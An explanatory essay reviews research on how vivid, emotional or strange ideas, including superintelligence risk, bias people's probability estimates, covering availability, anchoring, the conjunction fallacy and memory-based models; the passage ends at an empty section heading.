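# How Vivid and Strange Ideas Affect Probability Estimates

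## What are vividness, affect and weirdness, and when is a probability estimate biased?

People sometimes have to estimate the probability of an event that has rarely or never happened, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic from an engineered virus, or a terrorist attack on a particular flight. Without a long record of cases, they rely on their impressions of the event. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied the mental shortcuts (heuristics) that people use for such judgements and the systematic errors (biases) that result. Some of these errors depend on how gripping an idea is, and some on how strange it sounds.

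Superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work, is both gripping and strange. Some think that people overrate its dangers because the idea is gripping. The psychologist Steven Pinker includes robots that enslave us in a growing list of doomsday fears, and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* describes extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely and the whole issue as "emotive". Others think that people underrate the same dangers because a machine that outwits and destroys humanity sounds like nonsense. Both pressures can act on the same estimate, though it can't end up both too high and too low, and each side may be right about different people.

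### The good-story bias and the absurdity heuristic

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) supposes that films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic. Writers choose scenarios that make good stories, and these come to feel real to audiences because they are familiar. People would then overestimate the probability of such scenarios and underestimate that of dull ones, which Bostrom calls the good-story bias. His example of a dull scenario is humankind suddenly going extinct, without warning and with no other civilisation to take its place. He thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes repelling an invasion of monsters or robot warriors. But it would be no fun to watch, and people who never see it on screen may dismiss it as far-fetched.

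Anyone who accepts this should shift probability from dramatic scenarios to boring ones. Bostrom adds that the correction may also raise the total probability of existential risks, meaning those that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that heroes in films usually win, so audiences know few scenarios in which everybody dies.

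Correcting for the good-story bias would therefore lower the probability estimates for some AI catastrophes but might raise them for others, so the bias is not simply a reason to worry less about AI. A war against robot soldiers makes an excellent film, so its estimate would fall. In Bostrom's own example, someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This scenario is harder to film because it gives a hero little to do, so its estimate might rise.

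Bostrom does not measure how strong the bias is. He calls the data on risk estimation ambiguous. Many people think the public overestimates well-publicised risks such as plane crashes and murders, but one study he cites found the data consistent with rational estimates. Much of that research concerns risks to the individual, and he warns against applying its results to human extinction.

The opposite worry is that people use the absurdity heuristic, which means treating a claim as impossible or negligible because it sounds absurd. The blog post *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* describes an imaginary man who hears about evolution, is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans, and sees no need to think about it further.

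### Three properties that can come apart

Vividness is how concrete, detailed, image-rich and emotionally engaging a description is. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) adopts a widely used definition from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who describe vivid information as emotionally interesting, likely to call up images, and close in time, in space or to the senses. Experimenters make a message vivid by replacing a scientific diagram with a photograph, statistics with one person's story, or abstract words with concrete ones. *Beyond the Obvious*, a paper on mental imagery and decisions, gives the example of a recent argument with a co-worker, which is vivid, unlike the company's benefits. Some psychologists also use the word for a person's ability to form clear mental pictures, which is a separate matter because someone who lacks that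 ability can still read a vivid description.

Affect is the feeling that something is good or bad. *The Affect Heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2012) includes unconscious feelings in its definition, so affect can be weaker than fear or joy. Even the words "treasure" and "hate" produce a little of it. Someone who judges a risk by this feeling is using the affect heuristic.

Weirdness is how far a claim departs from what people find familiar or intuitive. It describes people's reaction to the claim, not the claim's probability. In *The Weirdness of the World*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the weird as whatever defies the conventional, predictable and readily understood, and says that our sense of normality, which changes and varies between cultures, is "no rigorous index of reality". His earlier essay *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* calls a view "crazy" if it is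 contrary to common sense and the evidence does not compel us to believe it. The second condition is needed because conflict with common sense does not settle whether a view is true.

Vividness, affect and weirdness can occur separately. A colour photograph of a kettle in an advertisement is vivid, but nobody finds kettles strange and few people have feelings about them. Cancer carries strong affect without being weird, and the word alone is enough to cause dread. The Stanford Center on Longevity, summarising work on the affect heuristic, notes that people see well-known, dreaded hazards such as cancer as riskier than less dreaded ones such as accidents. The twin paradox of relativity theory, an example from Schwitzgebel's book, is weird but stirs little emotion in most people. Physicists accept that a twin who flies off at nearly the speed of light and returns will have aged much less than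 the one who stayed at home.

Vividness and affect are harder to separate in the laboratory than in these examples. Blondé and Girandola use a definition that counts emotional interest as part of vividness, so the two concepts already overlap. If an experimenter adds a photograph of a crash victim to a road-safety leaflet, the leaflet becomes both more concrete and more upsetting. If readers' estimates then rise, the experimenter can't tell which change caused the increase.

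### Probability, decision weight, worry and action

Strictly speaking, a probability estimate is a number that someone states, such as "1 in 100". Researchers and commentators often infer people's estimates from something else, and those inferences can be wrong.

Suppose a woman says her house has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding this year, that a flood would cost her $10,000, and that she pays $300 for insurance. Her expected loss is only $100, but her purchase doesn't show that she privately puts the chance at 3 in 100. She may believe her stated estimate but give the flood more weight in her decision than its probability justifies (psychologists call this a decision weight), or she may know that a $10,000 bill would ruin her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reports the reverse: people refuse flood insurance even when heavy subsidies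 hold its price far below the fair value. One early explanation was that people who live on flood plains cannot conceive of a flood larger than those they remember, which would be a fault in the estimate. But people who estimate the risk correctly and never get round to acting on it would also go uninsured.

Worry is also different from probability. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that superintelligence attracts too much worry. They borrow from the psychologist Elke Weber the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, and they fear that Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, uses up worry that would otherwise go to climate change. Their central distinction is between changes in worry that follow from new evidence and changes with some other cause, such as a new film with appealing actors. This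 distinction is useful for probabilities too. But they say they offer no analysis of how likely an unfriendly superintelligence is, so their argument cannot show that anyone's probability is too high. They also accept that a researcher busy with a cancer treatment may leave worrying about the climate to others. Such a person could reasonably give a climate disaster a high probability and hardly worry about it.

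Most research on persuasion measures willingness to act. Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 of a standard deviation and intentions by 0.39, compared with pallid versions of the same message. These small-to-medium effects are good evidence that vividness can persuade, but weak evidence about how it affects probability estimates, which were not the outcome measured. For example, a photograph of a diseased lung might lead a smoker to plan to quit without changing the smoker's estimate of the chance of cancer.

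### How an estimate of a one-off event can be biased

If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to an event that happens once or never, the outcome cannot show whether 10% was right. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk for the people who had to decide, because a probability should be judged by the knowledge available when someone states it. The later finding that ignition was impossible does not by itself make an estimate above zero a mistake. Bias can still be detected in three ways.

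One way to check probability estimates for bias is to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance occur. To find out whether gripping ideas distort the estimates, we have to separate forecasts about gripping events from forecasts about dull ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of 100 events, and 20 of them happen. If 50 of the events were gripping and only 4 of those happened, while 16 of the 50 dull ones did, the forecaster overrated the gripping events (8% happened) and underrated the dull ones (32% happened), and the two errors cancelled out in the total. Calibration can only be measured over a series of forecasts, and extending a good record on short-range questions to superintelligence assumes that the same skill carries over.

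Probability estimates can be shown to be incoherent without knowing any outcomes. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a disaster will kill a tenth of humanity this century. The same person, asked which kind of disaster will do so first, gives 4% to nuclear war, 5% to a pandemic and 6% to AI. These sum to 15%, which is more than the 10% given for any disaster, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Yudkowsky describes a famous example of the same kind of error. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave 88 undergraduates a sketch of Linda, a bright former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and 89% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". That ranking must be wrong because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

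He also reports a study of business students who were about to fly to Bangkok. One group would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, a second group $13.90 for the round-trip flight, and a third $7.44 for the whole trip, including the flights. The students would pay least for the insurance that covered the most. This evidence is weaker than the Linda result, because no single student gave contradictory answers and the figures are prices, which can depend on more than probability. We also can't tell from incoherence alone which estimate is wrong. In the disaster example, the estimates for the vivid parts may be too high or the estimate for the vague whole too low, so a person who fixes the sum by lowering the AI estimate is guessing that the error was there.

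The remaining way to detect bias is an experiment in which two groups receive the same relevant facts but differ in something that should not affect their judgment. In a study from jury research that Yudkowsky cites, two groups judged whether a city had been negligent in not posting a watchman at a drawbridge, where a blockage might cause a flood. The city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who had only the information the city had at the time, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to call for precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had occurred, 57% found the city negligent. The outcome should not have counted, because the city could not have known it in advance. A third group learned of the flood but was told to ignore hindsight, and 56% of them still found the city negligent.

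An experiment of this kind shows that an irrelevant factor moved the estimates, and in which direction, but not which group came closer to the truth. Agar and Vilaça similarly argue that if people care too little about climate change, a film with no new evidence may bring their worry closer to what the threat deserves. People can also disagree about what is irrelevant, because a detailed description sometimes contains information that a bare one lacks.

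### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a precise sense to "relevant". It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the claim starts at 1%, an observation with a ratio of 10 raises its odds from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate.

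Studios would make a frightening film about a robot uprising whether or not an uprising was likely, so seeing the film has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A viewer who thought an uprising had a 1% probability before the film should still think it has about a 1% probability afterward. If the viewer's estimate rises to 3%, the odds have roughly tripled, and the film has had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.

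The absurdity heuristic produces an error of a different size. Philosophers disagree over whether a claim's strangeness is evidence against it, but assume that it is, with a likelihood ratio of 1/5. The claim that stood at 1:99 then falls to 1:495, or about 0.2%. Strong evidence in its favour, with a ratio of 100, would raise it to 100:495, or about 17%. The man who refuses to think any further about evolution never takes the evidence in its favour into account.

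## Does an event seem more likely when it is easy to remember or imagine?

A film about a robot uprising may make viewers think one is more likely, even though the film contains no evidence that one is coming. The best-known explanation is the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily instances or scenarios come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) suppose that many people have found an accidental nuclear war more probable after seeing a film that vividly portrayed one, just as drivers briefly feel that a crash is more likely after passing an overturned car.

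Judging an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind often works, because frequent events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event easy to recall. People can also use this shortcut without recalling much, because they sense in advance how easy recall would be. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, 28 people had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. For other categories, they named as many members as they could in that time. Across 16 categories, the average estimates and the average numbers of members named had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

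Tversky and Kahneman showed that this sense of ease can mislead by asking 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. It is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place, such as "ask", and 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters. The median estimate was that each letter comes first twice as often as it comes third. All five letters are more common in third place, and a typical text has about twice as many words with K in third place as words that begin with K. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

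Another study used two grids of crosses. Grid A had three rows of eight crosses, and grid B had nine rows of two. A path runs from top to bottom and passes through one cross in each row, so both grids have 512 paths (8³ for A and 2⁹ for B). Of 54 people, 46 thought A had more. Their median estimates were 40 paths for A and 18 for B. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that A's paths are easier to picture because they are shorter and more distinct from one another.

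The effect is smaller when people have just observed the frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman played a recording of paired personality traits, some related (selfish and greedy) and some not (lucky and discreet). Each pair appeared between one and four times. Listeners who were given one trait and asked for its partner recalled 41% of the related partners and 19% of the unrelated ones. Other listeners judged how often each pair had appeared. They were accurate on the whole, with a slight but consistent bias towards the related pairs.

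### Events with no list of instances

When an event has never happened, people have no past cases to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people instead construct scenarios, stories that lead from the present to the event, and judge its probability by how easily a plausible one comes to mind. For example, a couple's divorce seems likely to someone who can easily imagine how the marriage would break down. If no reasonable scenario comes to mind, people treat the event as impossible or very unlikely.

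The same habit could therefore raise estimates of vivid events and lower estimates of strange ones. A war started by a faulty radar is easy to imagine because films have shown it. A person may be unable to imagine a catastrophe unlike anything they have experienced, and may mistake that failure for evidence that it won't happen. This is one way the absurdity heuristic could arise.

Tversky and Kahneman also expect scenarios to mislead people in more specific ways. People find it hard to follow several factors that change together, so they imagine futures in which one obvious thing changes and everything else stays the same. In a conflict, they think of their own plans more readily than their opponent's, so they expect the opponent to show less initiative than they do. A compelling scenario can also keep people from thinking of other scenarios, particularly ones that end differently.

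Memories of real cases can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a clinician wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The relevant figure is the share of similar patients who did so. But patients who attempted suicide are more memorable than those who didn't, and the clinician may judge the risk by how closely this patient resembles them. If nearly all of them were severely depressed, the clinician may conclude that any severely depressed patient is in danger, although only a minority of depressed patients attempt suicide. If this patient resembles none of them, the clinician may be wrongly reassured.

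These suggestions about one-off events have less support than the findings about letters and grids. Tversky and Kahneman call the suggestions speculation, and in their experiments they used only questions whose answers they could check by counting.

### What do people think kills them?

Causes of death are closer than letters to the risks that people worry about, and official statistics record how many people die of each. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, the psychologists Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans about 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. They first presented the causes in pairs and asked which was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely it was.

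When asked which of two causes of death killed more people, the 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters usually chose correctly if one killed at least twice as many as the other. But they also made some large errors. Only 20% of the students thought strokes killed more people than all accidents combined, when strokes actually killed 85% more. Students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which actually killed about 20 times as many. They also thought asthma killed only slightly more people than botulism, when it killed more than 900 times as many.

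Comparisons can't show which of the two causes people have misjudged, so the researchers also asked for numbers of deaths. They told one group that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from other causes. The table gives some of the averages (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers).

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate divided by actual |
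|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 7.6 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1.2 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4.2 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.41 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.05 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.05 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.04 |

People overestimated most rare causes and underestimated common ones, so their estimates covered too narrow a range. This can happen without any effect of vividness, because someone who is unsure and gives a middling number for everything will make the same mistake.

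The better evidence for availability is that people gave very different estimates for causes of death that kill similar numbers. Tornadoes and lightning each killed about 100 people a year, but the average estimate for tornadoes was more than five times the one for lightning. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, but estimates for homicide were four times those for diabetes. The group's estimate for homicide was still less than half the true number, so it overestimated homicide only relative to less dramatic causes of similar size.

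To see where these differences came from, Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon. It reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and one from lightning. It reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was more common, and gave homicide more than 14 times as much space. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. The more deaths the newspaper reported from a cause, the more people tended to overestimate that cause relative to others of similar frequency, with a correlation of almost 0.6.

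The errors in the numerical estimates had almost no correlation with ratings of deadliness. This is evidence against a rival explanation, that people confuse how many deaths a disease causes with how deadly it is to those who have it, and so underestimate deaths from asthma because most people with asthma survive.

The newspaper figures don't show that vividness caused the errors. A reader with a perfect memory, who gave dull and dramatic deaths equal weight, would overestimate how common homicide is after reading a newspaper that mostly reported homicides. In a further experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues told people about the suspected causes of their errors, including uneven news coverage, and instructed them to avoid these errors, but people could not correct their estimates.

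### Imagining an event on request

Experimenters can separate the effect of imagining an event from the effect of news coverage by asking people to picture the event without giving them new facts about it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) did this with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning did.

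Carroll's other experiment had a mixed result. He asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champion the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. One would expect imagining a good season to raise both forecasts.

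In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) extended the method to events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime then thought that event was more likely to happen to them. The researchers also visited homeowners who would soon be able to buy cable television. Some heard a description of its benefits, and others heard about the same benefits while picturing themselves enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second.

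That difference is large, but it measures how many people subscribed, not how likely they thought an event was. The contest and arrest results are better evidence about probability estimates because the researchers asked for them directly.

If ease of imagining makes an event seem more likely, asking people to imagine something hard to picture should lower their estimates. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. They told students about an invented illness supposedly spreading on campus. One version had familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and the other had symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Some students only read about the illness, while others also tried to imagine having it. Compared with those who only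 read, students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness, and students who struggled to imagine the obscure ones thought they were less likely to.

This result suggests that thinking harder about a strange idea can make it seem less probable. The students who tried to imagine the obscure version of the illness spent more effort on it than those who only read about it, but came away less worried that they would catch it. This difference cannot be explained by an inflamed liver sounding rarer than a headache, because the readers saw the same symptoms.

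Explaining why an event might happen, like picturing it, makes people think it more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that this bias shrank when people also explained a different outcome, provided that it was plausible. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that one good scenario makes it harder to think of others.

Psychologists disagree about why explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Earlier researchers thought that people invent causes for the outcome, and that these causes then seem like reasons to expect it. But in Carroll's experiments, people who both imagined and explained an outcome gave the same answers as people who only imagined it. If the invented causes produced the effect, explaining the outcome should have made it seem even more likely.

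In all these experiments, the participants also knew that a researcher had chosen the event. A student asked to picture a Carter victory may take the request as a hint that this outcome is worth thinking about. But this can't easily explain why imagining obscure symptoms lowered estimates, since the researchers had chosen those too.

### When vivid wording makes little difference

Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed the experiments on vividness in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* and found little support for the idea that vivid messages generally make events seem more likely. Most studies that compared vivid and dull versions of the same information found no difference in people's judgments. Concrete language and photographs usually did not make a message more influential, but individual case histories often influenced people more than statistics did. The later meta-analysis by Blondé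 and Girandola does not overturn this conclusion because it did not examine probability estimates.

These weak results are compatible with the imagination experiments because the two kinds of study change different things. Carroll's students imagined an event they might not otherwise have pictured, whereas a reader given a colourful account of a house fire instead of a plain one could probably picture the fire either way. Outside the laboratory, a vivid story may matter mainly because people read it and skip the dull one. Laboratory experiments can't detect this effect if participants have to read whatever they are given.

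Probability estimates can also change substantially without any mental image. In *Anchoring and Adjustment* (1993), the psychologist Scott Plous describes surveys about nuclear war that he gave to more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987. He asked some of them whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% (99% in one version). Everyone then gave their best estimate. Compared with people who saw no figure, those who saw 1% gave lower estimates and those who saw 90% or 99% gave higher ones.

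Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little, even when the number is plainly arbitrary. In the original demonstration, which Plous recounts, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 45% when the wheel stopped at 65 and 25% when it stopped at 10.

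The anchors affected Plous's respondents regardless of how familiar they were with nuclear issues or how worried they were, even though most had probably thought about nuclear war before. Lichtenstein and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave one group the figure of 50,000 deaths a year from motor accidents and another the figure of 1,000 deaths a year from electrocution. The group given the electrocution figure made lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes of death.

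Vivid scenarios often come with numbers, which makes it harder to tell whether the vividness itself raised people's estimates. If a documentary about nuclear war mentions that an expert puts the chance at 50%, viewers may give higher estimates afterward mostly because of the number rather than the images.

### Why people ignore disasters they have not experienced

People who rely on memory may underestimate disasters they have not experienced, such as a flood larger than any they have seen. But people do not neglect every rare event. They buy lottery tickets, and the students in Lichtenstein's study thought botulism killed 190 times as many people as it did.

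The answer may depend partly on how people learn about a risk. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered students a choice between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 on average, slightly more than the certain loss. Some students read these odds, while others had to discover them by pressing buttons on a screen, seeing one outcome per press, for as long as they liked before choosing.

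Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons. The difference went the other way for gains. A 10% chance of winning 32 attracted 48% of the students who read about it and 20% of those who sampled it. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. People tend to choose as if a rare outcome were more probable than it is when they read about it, and less probable than it is when they have to find it for themselves.

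Small samples explain much of the gap. The students typically made about 15 presses, or seven or eight for each button. Someone who tries a gamble seven times, with a 10% chance of a loss each time, has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss (0.9 to the seventh power). If they never see one, the gamble appears to carry no risk of loss. The same arithmetic applies to disasters. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, a family that lives there for 30 years has a 74% chance of never being flooded.

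These were choices, and a student might have judged the odds correctly and still liked the gamble. But a student who never saw the loss of 32 could not have known it existed, so at least some of the gap must come from beliefs.

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) tracked flood insurance in American communities before and after large floods. The number of people with insurance rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell steadily to its earlier level within about a decade, even though the danger remained. People seem to have forgotten the flood, or moved away and been replaced by others who had never seen it.

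Gallagher also looked at communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with ones that had. Insurance take-up there rose about a third as much as in the flooded communities, probably because residents had watched the flood on the local news.

Some of this response may be reasonable, since people who didn't know their risk can learn about it from a flood. Gallagher's preferred explanation is that people do learn from floods but give little weight to those in the distant past. The decline is harder to justify, because a flood ten years ago is still evidence about how often a river floods.

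### How unrelated memories could shape an estimate

In *Imagining the Future*, the economists Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) try to explain both overestimation and neglect with one model of memory. They apply it to new risks, such as COVID in 2020, for which people have few memories of the event itself.

In the model, a person who wonders how likely an event is does one of two things. Sometimes the person remembers a statistic and reports it. Otherwise the person draws on experiences, which include things that happened to friends or appeared in the media. Each experience e has a similarity to the event, written S(e), which lies between 0 and 1. The more similar an experience is, the more likely the person is to recall it:

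**chance of recalling e = S(e) ÷ total similarity of all the person's experiences**

Because the model divides by the total, each extra memory lowers the chance of recalling the others. This effect is called interference.

The person then uses the recalled experience to imagine the event, which the model calls simulation. The chance that this succeeds, written σ(e), is higher for more similar experiences. The estimate from experience is the average of these chances, with each experience counted by how likely the person is to recall it:

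**estimate from experience = sum of (chance of recalling e × σ(e))**

Experiences of other events can also make an event seem more likely by helping people imagine it. Someone who has never known of a COVID death can imagine one by thinking of a grandfather who died of pneumonia.

For example, suppose a woman wants to estimate the chance that an infected person will die of COVID. She remembers a friend's flu, which has a similarity of 0.4 and a 5% chance of helping her imagine a COVID death. She also remembers six hardships unrelated to health, such as losing a job, each with a similarity of 0.1 and no chance of helping her imagine a COVID death. The similarities add up to 1, so she thinks of the flu 40% of the time, and her estimate is 0.4 × 5% = 2%.

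Suppose that she had also seen her father in hospital with pneumonia, with a similarity of 0.5 and a 20% chance of helping her imagine a COVID death. Her estimate would be (0.4 × 5% + 0.5 × 20%) ÷ 1.5 = 8%. If she had instead been through five more hardships like losing a job, the total similarity would rise by the same amount, but her estimate would fall to 1.3%, because these memories would come to mind instead of the flu. In both cases her estimate would change even though she would have learned nothing about COVID. An experience raises the estimate if its σ(e) is above the current estimate, and lowers it if it is below.

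Interference also makes each additional frightening memory raise the estimate by less. Remembering a second hospital stay like her father's would raise her estimate from 8% to 11%, half as much as the first did.

Finally, the model mixes the estimate from experience with the statistic. If θ is the probability that a person relies on experience, the average estimate is:

**average estimate = (1 − θ) × true probability + θ × estimate from experience**

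If the true probability is 0.68%, θ is one half and the experience-based estimate is 8%, the average is about 4.3%. The model predicts that people on average overestimate sufficiently rare events, because almost any success in imagining such an event pushes the average above the true probability. It also implies that people give low estimates for events unlike anything they have experienced, because they have no memories to help them imagine those events. Strange ideas would then seem less likely than equally probable ideas that resemble something familiar.

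#### The COVID surveys

Bordalo and colleagues surveyed 4,525 Americans in 2020 and asked how many of 1,000 people infected with COVID would die. The median answer implied a death rate of 3.3% and the mean 8.6%, while scientific estimates at the time were about 0.68%. People who had been hospitalized in the past year for something other than COVID gave an average of 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. The model predicts this difference if people use their own illnesses to imagine other people's deaths.

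The average obscures the fact that young people overestimated their risk while older people underestimated it. People aged 18 to 30 put their own chance of dying, if infected, at 8% on average, when it was about 0.01%. Those aged 69 and over put theirs at 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%. In the model, older people's estimates are lower because a lifetime of other memories interferes with imagining a death from COVID. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* cites a 2021 study which found that imagining a personalised scenario selectively raised older adults' perceived risk of spreading or catching the virus. Vivid images may therefore make estimates more accurate among people who underestimate a risk.

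In a larger analysis, people who had survived COVID gave higher estimates of the death rate than similar people who had not had it. Past illnesses and injuries were also associated with higher estimates, while hardships such as poverty or military service were associated with slightly lower ones, as they are in the worked example. Together, the measured factors accounted for only about 13% of the variation in people's estimates.

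People who gave high estimates of the share of Americans with red hair also gave high estimates of COVID deaths. The average COVID estimate was 12.2% among the third of people with the highest red-hair estimates and 7.0% among the third with the lowest. Fear can't easily explain this, since few people are afraid of red hair. Bordalo and colleagues interpret the red-hair estimate as a sign of how much a person relies on experience. A simpler explanation is that some people give high numbers to every question. The evidence against this is that people with high red-hair estimates mostly reacted more strongly to their experiences, including those that lowered estimates.

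A larger weakness of the COVID evidence is that the surveys are not an independent test of the model, because the researchers built it to explain the first patterns they had noticed.

#### The cyberattack experiment

Bordalo and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2023, with predictions registered in advance. They asked 3,000 people how likely they were to suffer significant harm from a major cyberattack in the next five years. Before this question, they prompted three randomly chosen groups to recall either a case of identity theft, a time of money trouble, or the death of a loved one from illness. A fourth group got no prompt. At the end, everybody rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how similar each experience was to a cyberattack. The averages were 5.95 for identity theft, 3.22 for money trouble and 1.95 for a death.

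Among people who had been through the experience, recalling identity theft raised estimates by 0.22 standard deviations and recalling money trouble raised them by 0.12. The effect of recalling a death was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These effects are small, but they follow the order of the similarity ratings. The participants had these memories before the experiment, so a prompt to remember would have changed nothing if they had been using everything they knew.

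How similar two events seem depends partly on the person. People who saw a loved one's death as relatively similar to a cyberattack raised their estimates by 0.22 of a standard deviation after recalling it, while those who saw little similarity did not. The same prompt may therefore frighten one person and not another, which could be one reason experiments on vividness so often produce conflicting results.

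The experiment gives less support to interference. If recalling one memory makes others harder to recall, people who have just recalled something very similar to a cyberattack should be less influenced by the rest of their experiences. In the whole sample they were less influenced, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.21). It was statistically significant only among people who had also given high estimates on an unrelated question about snowfall in American cities. According to the model, these people should rely most on experience.

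## Do added details make a forecast more or less believable?

A forecast that describes how an event would come about is easier to imagine than one that only names the event, but it is less likely to come true because more things have to happen. The probability that two events both happen can never exceed the probability of either one. People who judge the pair more probable commit the conjunction fallacy, as most students did when they thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, looked for the same error in forecasts.

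### Floods, earthquakes and the invasion of Poland

In April 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 Canadian undergraduates to estimate the probability of several events in 1983, on a nine-step scale from below 0.01% to 50% or more. Half of the students judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The geometric mean estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. California is in North America, so the second event is one way for the first to happen and cannot be more likely.

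Professional forecasters did no better. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom worked as analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

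Each forecaster saw only one version, and the two averages don't show which group was further from the truth. Tversky and Kahneman allow for errors in both groups. Reading about the invasion of Poland may have made a very unlikely event seem too likely, and the forecasters who didn't read about it may have given too low an estimate because they couldn't think of anything that would cause a break in relations.

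Some details raise estimates more than others. When Tversky and Kahneman added a dramatic rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, the average estimate rose only from 0.22% to 0.36%. They suggest that people who imagine such a fall already have high prices in mind. In another problem, people ranked the probability of possible facts about a man called Mr. P. Some read that he had killed one of his employees, and others that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. The version with the motive got the higher average ranking, although the version without it also covers killing for revenge or in self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman conclude from such problems that adding a motive or cause tends to make an event seem more probable when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted.

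People may overestimate the probability of a detailed forecast because they start from the wrong quantity. When asked how likely it is that Russia will invade Poland and diplomatic relations will be broken off, they may think about how likely the break would be if Russia invaded. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break half the time. The probability of both is 0.5%, but people may anchor on 50% and give an estimate that is too high.

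Answers to a question about heart attacks give some support to this explanation. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher estimate for the percentage of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for the percentage of all men who had had one. On average, the students who made this error estimated that 45% of men met both conditions. A different group estimated, on average, that 59% of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. The first group had evidently not just answered the second group's question, but thinking about it may have raised their estimates.

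### Do people misunderstand the question?

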